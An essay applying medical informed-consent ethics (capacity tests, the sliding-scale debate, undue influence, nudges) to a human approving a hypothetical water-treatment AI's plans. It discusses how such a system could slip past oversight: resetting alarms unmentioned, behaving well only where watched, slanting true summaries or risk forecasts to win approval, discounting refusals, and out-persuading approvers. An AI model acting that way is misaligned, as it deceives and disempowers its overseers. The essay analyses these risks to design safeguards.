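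Davies and Parker, in *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries*, would let such patients formally transfer the decision to a medical professional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bioethicists usually disapprove of giving a doctor complete discretion, but an arrangement that the patient can end whenever she likes is easier to accept. Some philosophers also think consent can be valid if the patient knows she understands poorly and wants the treatment anyway. She seems better placed than someone who wrongly believes she understands, because she knows she is relying on the doctor and can ask whether she should.

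A feeling of trust is not a good enough reason to rely on someone. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) describe experiments in which robots led people to pour orange juice on a plant and to take a wrong turn in an evacuation exercise. Berzuk and colleagues worry that people, however well informed, may be unable to decide meaningfully about robots that trigger social instincts.

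A patient's trust is reasonable when she has evidence beyond the doctor's own assurances. This evidence can include that he passed examinations set by other doctors, how his earlier patients fared, and that he can lose his license or be sued. She should trust him less where his interests differ from hers, for example if he earns more by operating. However skilled he is, he can't know how much she would mind losing the use of her hand unless she tells him.

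### How a plan works, what it does, and whether anyone wants it

For an approver, understanding a plan could mean knowing how it works, what it will cause, or whether she wants that result. Patients seldom know much about how their treatment works. Few people who take an antibiotic could explain how it kills bacteria, but their consent is still considered valid. In *A Puzzle about Consent in Research and in Practice*, Chwang argues that what a doctor must disclose depends on what the patient needs to know to decide, and patients can usually decide without knowing the biology.

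Perhaps the water manager, too, need not follow the chemistry if she knows what will come out of the taps, what could go wrong, and whether the town would accept it. But a surgeon's estimate that 1 percent of patients will be paralyzed is based on what happened to earlier patients, and others can check it. No public water supply has used the new compound, so the manager has only the system's forecast. She understands what the system predicts, but not necessarily what will happen. Someone who could follow the mechanism would have another way to test the prediction.

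People may also care about the means. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a transfusion may want the same recovery as other patients but object to the method. If the manager looked only at costs and water quality, she would not learn that the system planned to reset the alarms, and she might object to that even if no main ever burst.

Her own wishes may be uncertain too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions experiences that change a person so much that she cannot grasp beforehand what they will be like. Letting the AI run the whole plant might be similar on a smaller scale. After ten years, the staff might have lost the skills to run it themselves and no longer mind. It is hard to say whether the town wants that outcome now.

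The manager probably understands enough to give permission if she understands the results and knows whether she wants them, provided that the forecast has some independent support and she has heard about any means she might object to. That is not enough to catch errors, since a wrong forecast may look as convincing to her as a correct one.

### When approval is supposed to check loyalty

The fiduciary answer would be convenient for AI because it does not depend on the approver's knowledge. The manager could say that she does not understand the chemistry but trusts the system to act for the town. A patient can reason this way because medical schools, licensing boards and courts check, though imperfectly, whether her surgeon is loyal, so she does not have to use her consent to find out.

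People often want a human to approve an AI's actions because they are unsure of its goals. If the manager approves a plan because she assumes the system is loyal, her approval is no evidence that it is, since she would have approved a disloyal system's plan for the same reason. She may still have given permission, as a patient does when she asks her doctor to decide, but her approval protects the town no better than her reasons for trusting the system do.

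Those reasons would have to come from somewhere else. The system's two-year record gives her some evidence, but mostly about small changes whose results she could see, and a capable system with bad goals might behave well on just those. Engineers who do not work for the developer could test it on problems whose answers they know, including some where the best plan for the town would cost the developer money. If it did well, she would have better reason to rely on it in similar cases, though perhaps not for a chemistry that nobody has tried.

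Without such evidence she can still refuse. Sreenivasan asked why an ignorant decision to join a trial should count for less than an ignorant decision to stay out, if the trial is a good bet for the participant. Bromwich answers that a patient who refuses without understanding may lose a benefit, but nobody has violated her rights, whereas operating on her because she consented without understanding may violate them. Similarly, the manager can keep the old treatment without understanding the new one, although residents will then go on drinking by-products that the new treatment might have reduced.

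## Capacity to decide, and whether the standard should rise with the risk

Studies of consent forms measure what people understand, whereas capacity is the ability to understand information and use it to reach a decision. A patient who wasn't listening may have capacity and still know almost nothing about her operation, and her doctor can explain it again. If she lacks capacity, her consent is invalid however well he explains, and someone else has to decide for her. Doctors usually judge capacity themselves, because sending every doubtful case to a judge would overwhelm hospitals and courts.

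*Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) describes a 75-year-old woman with diabetes and a gangrenous ulcer on her left foot. A surgeon recommends amputating the leg below the knee. She refuses because she feels she has lived long enough and doesn't want to lose part of her body before she dies. Her internist, who has known her for fifteen years, has noticed that she has become more confused over the past year, and she now seems depressed. A clear-headed person might give the same reason, so he can't tell from her answer whether she is able to decide.

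### The four abilities

The most widely used test comes from Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso, who drew four abilities from American legal standards in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988). The patient must be able to understand the relevant information, appreciate how it applies to her, reason about her options, and express a choice.

The internist can test the woman's understanding by asking her to explain in her own words what is wrong with her foot, what the surgeon proposes and what will happen without the operation. Appreciation is separate, because she might explain that untreated gangrene kills people and still believe that her own foot is healing. Delusions and extreme denial are the most common causes of failure to appreciate. To test her reasoning, he asks why she prefers one option to the other. He judges how she reached her decision rather than whether it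 is a good one, since patients may make choices that others find unreasonable. Almost anyone who is awake can express a choice, but a patient who keeps changing her mind because of a psychiatric or neurological illness may fail this test.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* notes that some accounts add values as a fifth element. The four abilities take the patient's values as given, which causes trouble in illnesses that seem to change them. A patient with anorexia may reason well and still refuse treatment because she cares more about being thin than about staying alive. Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, considers whether such a refusal might not count because the value behind it comes and goes and conflicts with what she has cared about for years. If so, he writes, the problem is that the choice is not authentic,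 and her ability to make decisions may be intact. He also warns that overruling people by appealing to values they don't currently hold is dangerous.

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets a similar test for England and Wales. A person is unable to make a decision if she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision. The inability must also result from an impairment of the mind or brain, or a disturbance in how it works. The Act does not list appreciation, but a patient who does not believe she has gangrene can hardly weigh that diagnosis when deciding.

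The Act requires everyone to assume that a person has capacity until someone establishes that she lacks it. Nobody may treat her as unable to decide before taking all practicable steps to help her, or merely because her decision is unwise. Because of the word "merely", a doctor may take an unwise decision as a reason to look more closely at how the patient made it, but he can't conclude from the decision alone that she lacks capacity.

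### How often patients lack capacity

Doctors are poor at judging capacity without a method. In one study Appelbaum cites, five physicians watched videotapes of the same assessments, and their judgments agreed no more often than chance. Giving physicians the specific legal criteria raised the agreement score from 0.14 to 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The most widely used formal instrument is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), a structured interview. The examiner fills it in with the patient's own diagnosis and the treatment on offer, so it tests her on the decision she faces. An experienced examiner needs about 20 minutes to conduct and score it. It gives a score for each of the four abilities, and different examiners usually give similar scores. *Competence to Consent and Its Relationship With Cognitive Function* notes that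 it has no passing mark, so the examiner still has to decide whether the scores are good enough. Appelbaum discloses that he earns fees from sales of the test's manual and forms.

Incapacity is common in hospitals, and doctors often miss it. One study of 302 medical inpatients with acute conditions estimated that as many as 48 percent were unable to consent to treatment, and their clinical teams had noticed only about a quarter of these. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* cites a review of 37 studies in which a median of 29 percent of psychiatric patients lacked capacity for treatment decisions. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* describes an early study by Grisso and Appelbaum in which 22 of 92 people hospitalized with major depression were impaired in at least one decision-making ability. These groups differ too much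 to compare directly, but the figures suggest that a psychiatric diagnosis is a poor substitute for testing capacity.

The rates also depend on whom doctors choose to assess. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* examined the records of more than 17,000 inpatients in South London over the years in which the Mental Capacity Act took effect. The share of assessed patients who lacked capacity fell during that time, probably because doctors had at first assessed only patients who obviously lacked capacity and later began assessing others routinely.

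MacCAT-T scores don't determine where to draw the line between patients who have the capacity to decide and those who don't. Appelbaum thinks that a democracy should presume nearly everyone capable, so only patients at the very bottom of the range should lose the right to decide. He also thinks the line should be higher for more dangerous decisions, and philosophers have attacked this second view.

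### A higher bar for dangerous choices

Under a risk-relative standard, or sliding scale, a patient needs more decision-making ability when her choice could do her more harm. Appelbaum reports that a US presidential commission on medical ethics endorsed the idea and that many experts think courts already follow it. In *Re T* (1992), the English Court of Appeal also said that a more serious decision requires greater capacity.

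The philosopher James Drane proposed a version with three levels, which Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, summarize before criticizing it:

| The patient's choice | What he must show |
|---|---|
| Accepting a treatment that offers high benefit at low risk, with few alternatives | That he is aware of his situation and agrees |
| Choosing when the diagnosis is doubtful, the treatment is somewhat dangerous or may not work, or there are real alternatives | That he understands the risks and outcomes of each option and decides on that basis |
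| Making a life-threatening choice that doctors and the public would consider irrational | That he has thought the medical issues through and can relate them to his own values, for reasons that are not purely private |

Suppose an otherwise healthy man of forty has appendicitis, and pain and fever have left him a little muddled. He knows that he is ill and that the surgeon wants to operate, but he can't say much about the risks. If he agrees to the operation, he easily meets Drane's standard for capacity. If he refuses, he is likely to die, so the standard requires him to explain why. He can say only that he doesn't feel like having the operation, so by Drane's standard he lacks the capacity to refuse it.

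Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended much the same position in a 1989 book, *Deciding for Others*. They think a test of competence has to serve two values, the patient's control over his own life and his well-being. A low bar lets some patients harm themselves through decisions they were hardly able to make, while a high bar takes decisions away from people who could have made them. When a wrong refusal means death, the first kind of mistake is much worse, so it makes sense to raise the bar. When the patient accepts a safe operation that will save his life, there is little risk in taking him at his word.

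Buchanan and Brock accepted an odd consequence of their view, that a patient may be competent to consent to a treatment but not competent to refuse it.

### Able to say yes but unable to say no

Mark Wicclair used this consequence as an objection. He argued that a person who is able to make a decision must be able to decide it either way, whether the answer is yes or no.

Culver and Gert develop the point with the case of a severely depressed man. Drugs have failed, and he refuses electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctors think would probably cure him. He has also stopped eating and drinking in order to die. He has no delusions and understands his situation well. Suppose he feels slightly less hopeless one morning and agrees to treatment, then changes his mind just as the doctor is about to insert a drip. On the sliding scale, he has gained and lost capacity within a day, although he knows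 the same facts and thinks just as clearly as before.

They also imagine two doctors who disagree about a patient's puzzling symptoms. The patient knows they disagree and wants to wait and see. One doctor thinks waiting is fairly safe and judges him competent, while the other thinks it is dangerous and judges him incompetent. The doctors agree about everything in the patient's mind, so they are not really disagreeing about his competence.

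Buchanan and Brock wrote that doctors assess competence to find out whether a patient keeps the right to accept or refuse a treatment. Culver and Gert answer that a patient who would lose this right by refusing never had it. On their view, doctors who use the sliding scale have already decided that the refusal should not stand, and they call the patient incompetent so that they can still claim never to overrule a competent one.

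Culver and Gert would rather admit that doctors may occasionally overrule a patient who is able to decide. The refusal would have to be seriously irrational, meaning that it would lead to death or serious permanent injury and the patient has no adequate reason for it. A reason counts as adequate if any significant group of competent people regards it as adequate, so a Jehovah's Witness could still refuse a transfusion. In another of their cases, a man wants to live and knows that electroconvulsive therapy would probably cure him at little risk. He is so afraid of it that he can't sign the form, and he calls his fear stupid. Few people would let him die, even though he understands everything.

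Buchanan and Brock replied that this would overturn the law of informed consent and invite abuse, because people often call a choice irrational when they don't share the values behind it. That worry is serious, but the word "incompetent" can be abused in the same way. Culver and Gert point to *Rivers v. Katz* (1986), in which New York's highest court quoted with approval a list of signs of capacity. One sign was the absence of any "interfering pathologic motivational pressure," and a doctor could find such pressure in nearly anyone who disagreed with him.

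Den Hartogh thinks the two sides differ only in words, since both would treat the depressed man because of the danger he is in. He is probably right that the patient would be treated either way. But a doctor who has to admit she is overruling a capable adult may think harder about the decision than one who can write "lacks capacity" in the notes.

### More ability or more evidence

The sliding scale can survive Wicclair's objection in a modified form. Den Hartogh agrees with Wicclair that capacity has to cover both answers, because its function is to give the patient authority over the choice, whichever answer he gives. So if the man with appendicitis is too muddled to refuse surgery, his agreement would not be valid either, and the surgeon would need someone else's consent. But den Hartogh argues that risk may still raise the standard for the decision as a whole, because choosing between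 two options requires more of the man when one is fatal than when both are safe.

It follows that many patients who agree to life-saving treatment have given consent that would be found invalid if their capacity were examined. Doctors rarely notice, because they presume that patients have capacity and only assess it when something seems wrong. Den Hartogh defends this practice because the alternative is to examine everyone, which he thinks would be extremely paternalistic.

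Another reply is that danger should raise the amount of evidence doctors need but not the level of ability patients need, so a patient who is able to accept a treatment is also able to refuse it. Similarly, a bank asks for more identification before a large withdrawal, but the customer only has to be the account holder, whatever the amount. The surgeon can accept a yes from the man with appendicitis on slight evidence that he is able to decide, because little will go wrong if the surgeon is mistaken. If the man refuses, the surgeon should make sure he is able to decide. The refusal is also some evidence that he isn't. Den Hartogh compares it to a wrong answer to a sum, which doesn't prove that someone can't do arithmetic but gives us a reason to check.

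This explains well why doctors look into refusals, but it doesn't remove risk from the standard entirely. Suppose the surgeon examines the man thoroughly and is certain that his abilities are middling. More evidence won't help, and the surgeon still has to decide whether middling abilities are good enough when the man may die. Den Hartogh argues more generally against keeping risk out of the standard. If all that mattered were people's control over their own lives, we would only ask whether they could tell the options apart and pick one. We ask for more because we also care about what happens to them, so any standard we set already reflects some concern for their welfare.

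The evidential reply also fits awkwardly with English law, because the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires courts to decide every question of capacity on the balance of probabilities, however much is at stake.

### What an approver should have to show

A rising standard is easier to justify for people who approve AI actions than for patients. A patient who loses the right to decide loses control of her own body and may feel others no longer see her as an equal. Den Hartogh considers this the main reason to seek people's agreement even when their abilities are poor. The water manager would lose much less. The board gave her authority over the plant for the town's benefit, and it can demand more skill for more dangerous decisions without insulting her, just as regulators make pilots qualify separately for each type of large airliner. The presumption of capacity is also weaker here. Examining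 every patient would be oppressive, but a town may reasonably ask for some proof of capacity before one person changes the drinking water of 30,000 people.

The board could let her approve small changes to the pumps on her own, but require her to have recently passed drills on similar plans before she approves a new chemistry. The drills have an advantage over the MacCAT-T because a practice proposal with a deliberate flaw has a right answer. Appelbaum concedes that there is no clear standard for checking a doctor's judgment of capacity.

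Appreciation is probably the ability an experienced approver is most likely to lack. After two years of good results, the manager may be able to state that no public water supply has used the new compound and still feel that the forecast about it is as safe as the ones about pumping. Appelbaum suggests asking patients what makes them believe that a treatment will have the effect they expect. If the manager, asked a similar question, can only answer that the system has always been right, she has not appreciated how this proposal differs from the earlier ones.

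Ability also varies from hour to hour. Appelbaum advises doctors to assess a patient at least twice before finding her incapable, if time allows, and to address anything that may be clouding her mind, such as a fever or a sedative. Similarly, testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on. A manager who passes her drills on Monday morning has not shown that she can do as well at the end of a double shift, so the system should hold its riskiest proposals until she has rested.

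Culver and Gert don't object to requiring more ability for a complicated decision, because there is more to understand, but they do object to requiring it just because a decision is dangerous. Some of the most dangerous AI actions, such as deleting every record the utility holds, are easy to understand. Testing the manager's ability would do little good in such cases, and a second signature or a day's delay would help more.

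A high score on the four abilities would also not show that the manager could recognize a bad plan when its summary makes it look good. The abilities concern what a person does with information, and Appelbaum tells examiners to make sure first that the patient has received the right information. The manager could do perfectly on a summary that leaves out the alarms, and the test could then show only that she is able to give permission for the plan the summary describes.

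### When refusing is the dangerous choice

Doctors scrutinize refusals more than consents partly because, as Culver and Gert observe, the treatments doctors propose are almost always rational to accept. An approver can't assume this about an AI's proposals, since she has to decide whether they are good. So her approvals should get most of the scrutiny. If she had to defend every refusal but not her approvals, she would soon learn to approve.

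Her refusal also changes less than her approval, since it only keeps the old treatment running. So in most cases she should not have to show any particular ability before she refuses.

Refusing an action is sometimes more dangerous than approving it. Suppose a factory upstream spills a solvent, and the AI system proposes closing the river intake and supplying the town from storage. The manager, woken at three in the morning, thinks a sensor has failed and refuses. Under a risk-relative standard, she would have to show more decision-making capacity to refuse than to agree. This has some appeal, because anyone would want to be sure that she is fully awake and has understood the message.

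But the system itself estimates the danger. Just as the patient's competence depended on which of the two doctors was judging his symptoms, the manager's competence would depend on the system's forecast. The system could make it harder for her to refuse by predicting a disaster, and easier for her to agree by predicting that all will be well. A system with bad goals might do this on purpose, but an honest, overconfident one would also do it by accident.

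Den Hartogh's version of the standard is safer because it sets the bar for the whole choice. If either answer could poison the town, the utility should require two qualified people to agree, whatever the first one says. If there is doubt about the manager's state of mind, another person with authority over the plant should decide, never the system. The board could also authorize the system in advance to close the intake for an hour, which it can easily reverse, while the system wakes somebody up.

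The system might also discount her refusal because, judging by two years of her recorded decisions, it concludes that this one is out of character and not what she really wants. Den Hartogh's warning about overruling people on the basis of values they don't currently hold applies more strongly here, because the system would be relying on its own prediction of those values. It could tell her that the refusal seems out of character and ask whether she is sure, but if she is, it should accept her answer.

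Some refusals will still be bad, and the board may need to overrule a manager who is able to decide. It should then say that it is overruling her and give its reasons, as Culver and Gert would have doctors do, rather than look for evidence that she is unfit to decide.

### Wikler's problem

All these standards compare a person with the decision in front of her. The philosopher Daniel Wikler considered what would happen if she were compared with other people instead, in a chapter on human enhancement that Hanson (2009) quotes in *Future Incompetence*. Wikler observes that people with mild intellectual disabilities may not seem slow on some farms but become so when they move to the city. The majority has arranged the city to suit itself, and people who can't cope there need supervision, so society takes away some of their rights to protect them. Wikler then imagines that some people have had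 their intelligence greatly enhanced, and concludes that they would be entitled to take away everyone else's rights with the same humane intentions.

Hanson calls this a good test for paternalists, who may be less keen on rule by superior minds when they would be the ones ruled. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes the same worry about politics. Most people think it acceptable to run institutions that young children can't understand or take part in, and far abler beings might think the same about institutions that exclude us.

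A highly capable AI adviser could use Wikler's argument unchanged. If capacity is relative, the manager is to the water system roughly what a child is to her, and the system could treat her refusals as she would treat a child's. Her right to refuse would disappear as the capability gap grew, which is when the town would most want her to have it.

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, incapacity must result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, so nobody loses the right to decide merely because someone more intelligent exists. Wikler could reply that normal adults wrote that rule and set the threshold just below their own abilities. It is not obvious why an inability to weigh a decision should matter when dementia causes it but not when the ordinary limits of the human brain do.

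*Epistocratic Paternalism*, which is about whether the wise may rule, suggests a better answer. Knowing better does not by itself justify taking charge of someone. Taking charge becomes plausible only if her own competence is low enough and the other party would do enough better. A far more capable AI might easily meet the second condition, so the case depends on her competence. The manager can say what she wants for the town, notice when she isn't getting it, and change her mind as a result, and the system's greater ability doesn't make her any worse at this. A small child can do very little of it.

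Wikler's argument also depends on the abler party being well-meaning. Under the Mental Capacity Act, anyone who acts for a patient who lacks capacity must act in her best interests. So even if no human could judge the new chemistry, the town would still need grounds for believing that the system serves its interests before letting it decide, and superior intelligence is not evidence of that.

If capacity is a fixed threshold, the manager is not compared with the system, but some decisions may still be beyond every human's capacity. A plan might involve thousands of interacting changes, so that no summary short enough to read could include everything that matters. If nobody is able to make the decision, then by the medical rule nobody's approval of it is valid.

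A town could reach this point gradually, like the people in Wikler's example who move from the farm to the city. Each change the system makes to the plant may suit the system a little better and the human staff a little worse. The manager could run the old plant by herself, but after fifty sensible improvements she may be unable to judge the fifty-first, even though her abilities have not changed. She should therefore ask, before approving a change, whether she and her staff will be able to judge the next one.

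Under the Act, nobody counts as unable to decide until others have taken all practicable steps to help them. This rule is useful here too, because one such step is to change the decision. The system could propose using the new compound in one district for a month, with the old treatment ready to resume. The manager would then have to decide whether a month's measurements are good enough, which is much easier than judging a forecast about a compound that no town has used. This won't work for an action that can't be tried on a small scale or undone. People must then either accept approval from someone who isn't able to give it or do without the action, however good it might be. Doctors have rarely faced this choice, because when a patient can't decide, they can usually find another person who can.

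## Voluntariness when the adviser can predict and influence the answer

Consent also has to be voluntary. Even if the manager is fit to decide, receives a candid summary and understands all of it, her approval might not be her own decision. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp require a "substantial absence of control by others", which allows some influence. A patient who asks her sister what to do can still decide voluntarily.

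### Coercion, manipulation and persuasion

Faden and Beauchamp divide influences into three kinds. Coercion is a credible threat that forces someone to abandon the course she would have chosen. *Autonomy and couples’ joint decision-making in healthcare* describes a woman who chooses breast reconstruction because her partner threatens to leave her otherwise. Persuasion means convincing someone with reasons and facts that she remains free to reject. The same partner might point out that she cares a lot about her appearance and would feel more at ease after the surgery. Manipulation covers everything in between. A manipulator changes a person's options, or changes how she sees them by means other than good reasons.

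Manipulation is the hardest of the three to judge, because some of it is mild and some of it involves no falsehood. *Contemporary human rights violations in female sterilization care* lists deceiving people and withholding information as forms of manipulation, along with presenting information so that people draw predictable conclusions from it. In *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, Mandava and Millum (2013) consider a doctor who neither coerces volunteers nor offers undue inducements, but uses subtle tactics that make them more likely to enroll. They ask how much of this is acceptable.

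If the water system threatened to stop the pumps unless the manager approved the new chemistry, she would know something was wrong. She would be much less likely to notice if it held the proposal back until the week the board cut her budget.

### Pressure from relatives and doctors

The main English case on pressure from a relative is the Court of Appeal's *Re T* (1992). Miss T was about twenty, 34 weeks pregnant, and in hospital with severe pneumonia after a road accident. Her mother was a fervent Jehovah's Witness, but T had never joined the faith. Twice, just after being alone with her mother, T told staff unprompted that she did not want a blood transfusion. She signed a refusal form that nobody explained to her. A doctor also gave her the mistaken impression that there was an adequate substitute for blood.

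Her baby was stillborn, and her condition became critical. Her father and her boyfriend went to court, where a judge allowed the transfusion. He thought she had refused voluntarily but had not meant her refusal to apply if she would die without blood. The appeal judges agreed that the doctors could treat her, and two of them thought there was ample evidence that her mother's influence had invalidated the refusal.

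Lord Donaldson held that it does not matter how strongly others persuade a patient, so long as the decision is still hers. The decision is not hers if she states it only "for a quiet life", to satisfy someone else, or because she can no longer think for herself. He told doctors to consider who is persuading her and how much strength she has to resist, since pain and exhaustion weaken anyone. Lord Justice Staughton doubted that it helped to ask whether a decision was voluntary. Every decision results from some influence, he wrote, and a surgeon's advice normally influences the patient. He asked instead whether someone had led her away from her own wishes to a degree that the law considers undue, and he could offer no more precise test.

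Staughton's test works best when the patient has wishes the judges can discover. T had been living in a way her mother's faith condemned, and her father was sure she would rather accept a blood transfusion than die. The water manager has no earlier wish about the new compound, because she first heard of it from the system.

Doctors and nurses can pressure patients too. Pattinson (2002), in *Undue Influence in the Context of Medical Treatment*, discusses Mr U, who had agreed in writing that a clinic could store his sperm and that his wife could use it if he died. The clinic's ethical policy was against this. Two days before his wife was due for treatment, a nurse asked him to alter the form and, by his wife's account, strongly implied that the treatment would otherwise stop. He altered it, the treatment failed, and he died unexpectedly soon afterwards. The judge accepted that the pressure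 must have been considerable, but found it hard to believe that it had overborne the will of "an able, intelligent, educated man of 47". The Court of Appeal upheld her decision that the clinic could destroy the sperm.

Pattinson replies that intelligence and education do little to protect a patient who depends on an expert and badly wants what the expert controls. He notes that English courts protect patients more in financial dealings. If a patient enters a transaction with his medical adviser that calls for an explanation, the courts presume that he trusted the adviser, who must then prove that there was no improper pressure. Pattinson would apply a similar rule to treatment whenever an adviser has pressed a patient toward a particular decision and the patient's reluctance did not come from misunderstanding the science. The adviser would need strong evidence that the pressure was not improper,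 such as proof that the patient had independent advice.

This rule would suit AI better than the one the judge applied to Mr U. Like him, the manager is able and educated, but nearly everything she knows about the plan comes from the system, and she could hardly prove that it had influenced her improperly. If she refuses the new chemistry and the system keeps proposing it until she agrees, the company that built the system should have to show that she agreed for good reasons. Evidence that an independent engineer had advised her would help the company show this.

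### How far a recommendation moves people

Doctors more often influence patients by recommending a treatment than by pressing them to accept it. In *Fostering Patient Choice Awareness and Presenting Treatment Options Neutrally* (2021), Pieterse, Brandes and colleagues showed 684 people, about half of them patients, a video of a doctor describing two treatments and asked them to imagine being the patient. In some versions, the doctor added that he had had very good experiences with one of the treatments. On a scale from 0 (preferring that treatment) to 10 (preferring the other), people who heard this averaged 4.7 and the rest averaged 5.3.

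This is a small effect, from a stranger in a video of about four minutes. But the people he influenced felt they had about as much room to take part in the decision as the others did. They rated it 5.0 out of 7, compared with 5.1 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A patient may accurately report that she felt free to choose and still have moved toward the doctor's choice.

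Real doctors probably have more influence. *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making*, a prostate cancer study by Scherr and colleagues, found that the doctor's recommendation affected the choice of treatment more than the patient's own preference did. The recommendations depended mostly on the patient's age and the examination of his tissue, not on what he cared about. *Patient-Reported Factors Associated With Older Adults' Cancer Screening Decision-making* reviews studies in which older people tended to follow their doctors' advice to have or forgo screening, though this may be partly because doctors recommend what already suits the patient. In one study, however, 43 percent still wanted screening after a recommendation to stop. People may resist advice more easily when they already have a view of their own, as the manager might about her eastern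 mains but not about a compound she has never used.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, on whether AI can out-argue people who are very good at persuasion. The researchers were based mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI model that the researchers had instructed to persuade with information. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

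The AI models moved people about 13 points further than the control conversation did. The human persuaders had cash prizes to compete for, and all but the random members of the public had time to practice or prepare:

| Human persuaders | Points moved, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
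| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters received about eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

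The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more and writing faster. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. The total number of claims predicted how much people changed their views better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether they thought the partner had made things up.

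In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not study approval decisions. Their participants discussed policies they had no power over or decided what to do with £1. A manager who answers to her board has more reason to be careful, and a 13-point change in agreement would not always turn a refusal into an approval. The experiments also did not test whether an AI can predict how a particular person will answer, and the volume of information it gave seems to explain most of its success at persuasion.

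When the researchers contacted participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. This fading does little to protect approvals, because the manager's agreement only has to last until she clicks to approve.

The results also complicate the advice that a system should discuss a proposal at length with its approver. A long conversation helps people understand, but it also gives the AI time for the many claims that made it so persuasive. The utility could let the system answer the manager's questions as fully as she likes but limit its own case for the plan to the two-page summary. This might remove the advantage of making more claims, though even the restricted AI matched coached champions.

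### Kumar's problem

An AI system might determine the answer without intending to persuade anyone. In a 2024 post, *Consent across power differentials*, Ramana Kumar asks how to respect the wishes of someone over whom you have a lot of control. You can manipulate, even inadvertently, any sign you might use to find out what she wants.

Kumar gives the example of a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel, ask for and do in different settings, including how the child will respond to her own behavior. If she knows that the child will ask for the park when she mentions the swings, and ask to stay home when she mentions the rain, she can't find out what the child wants just by asking. Kumar wonders whether she can give the child a meaningful choice at all.

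Many real abuses of power come from selfishness, and Kumar gives advertising and colonization as examples. But he thinks the hardest part of the problem remains even when the stronger party acts out of love or a strong moral sense. The babysitter may want only what the child wants, but she still has to say something, and she can't forget what she knows about its effect. Kumar counts intelligence, speed and knowledge as forms of power, so the water system has power over the manager even though it can't open a valve without her. An AI that acted only on informed consent would have the same problem, because it would still have to word the request.

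### When every answer is honest

Suppose the manager asks whether the new compound is safe. The system could reply that no laboratory test has found any harm, or that no town has ever added the compound to its water. Both replies are true, and the system predicts that she will approve if she hears the first and refuse if she hears the second. It can give her both, but it still has to choose which to put first and how much to say about each.

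People are less likely to agree to an operation if they hear that it fails 10 percent of the time than if they hear that it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Kiener (2021) starts from this fact in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* and argues that a doctor can invalidate a patient's consent by making some evidence more prominent than the rest, even if the patient has all the relevant information.

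A ban on manipulation would clearly cover a system that chose the first reply because it would produce a yes, but it may not cover one that chose the reply for some other reason while knowing it would produce a yes. An outsider would find it hard to tell these systems apart. There might also be no intention at all, because a system that the developer trained on summaries managers had approved could have learned to favor reassuring facts without anyone planning it.

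Kiener thinks consent can be valid despite a hidden influence. In one of his cases, a patient named Betty refuses to believe that she has cancer, partly because her doctor is black. The doctor asks a white nurse from Betty's religious community to tell her to take the evidence seriously and then make up her own mind. She does, and agrees to surgery because of the evidence. The nurse's influence was hidden and exploited Betty's prejudice, but Kiener considers the consent valid because the influence left her free to weigh the facts. He proposes that a nudge undermines consent only if the person using it could not justify it to the patient.

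This is a better test than asking whether every statement was true. The system could justify telling the manager about groundwater twice on the grounds that she had overlooked it the first time, but it could not justify leading with the laboratory results on the grounds that she would otherwise have refused. But the system would also write the justification, and if it can predict which summary she will accept, it can probably predict which justification she will accept.

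Predicting the manager's answer does not take away her choice. A man who knows that his wife hates oysters can predict that she will refuse them, but he does not control her answer, because she would refuse them however he described them. The system controls the manager's answer only if she would approve the plan after one fair account of it and refuse it after another. The utility can test for this without knowing the system's intentions. It could have an outside engineer write a second summary from the same analysis, then give each summary to a different qualified employee. If one approved the plan and the other refused it, the manager should see both summaries before deciding. The system should also give her any fair account that it expects would change her answer, for the same reason that it should disclose a risk that would change it.

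Asking a few readers can't settle whether the system's wording influenced an approval, since two engineers may disagree about a plan however it is described. Someone also has to decide which descriptions are fair. Still, an approval that holds up when the manager reads a second description is better evidence of what the manager wants than one that depends on the system's wording.

### Room to change her mind

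Kumar thinks it is "a simplification too far" to treat consent as a single round in which the parties share information, agree on terms and act. Respecting someone also means giving her recourse, and room to change her mind or realize things she could not have anticipated. Medical consent provides a little of this, since a patient can usually withdraw, and *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* mentions rules that require a day's wait between asking for consent and acting on it. A waiting period would give the manager time to read without the system immediately answering every doubt.

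A right to reconsider protects her less if the system also writes the monthly reports on how the new chemistry is working, because it could influence her second decision as easily as the first. She would need information that does not pass through the system, such as water samples taken by her own staff and complaints from residents. The plant would also need to be able to run the old way.

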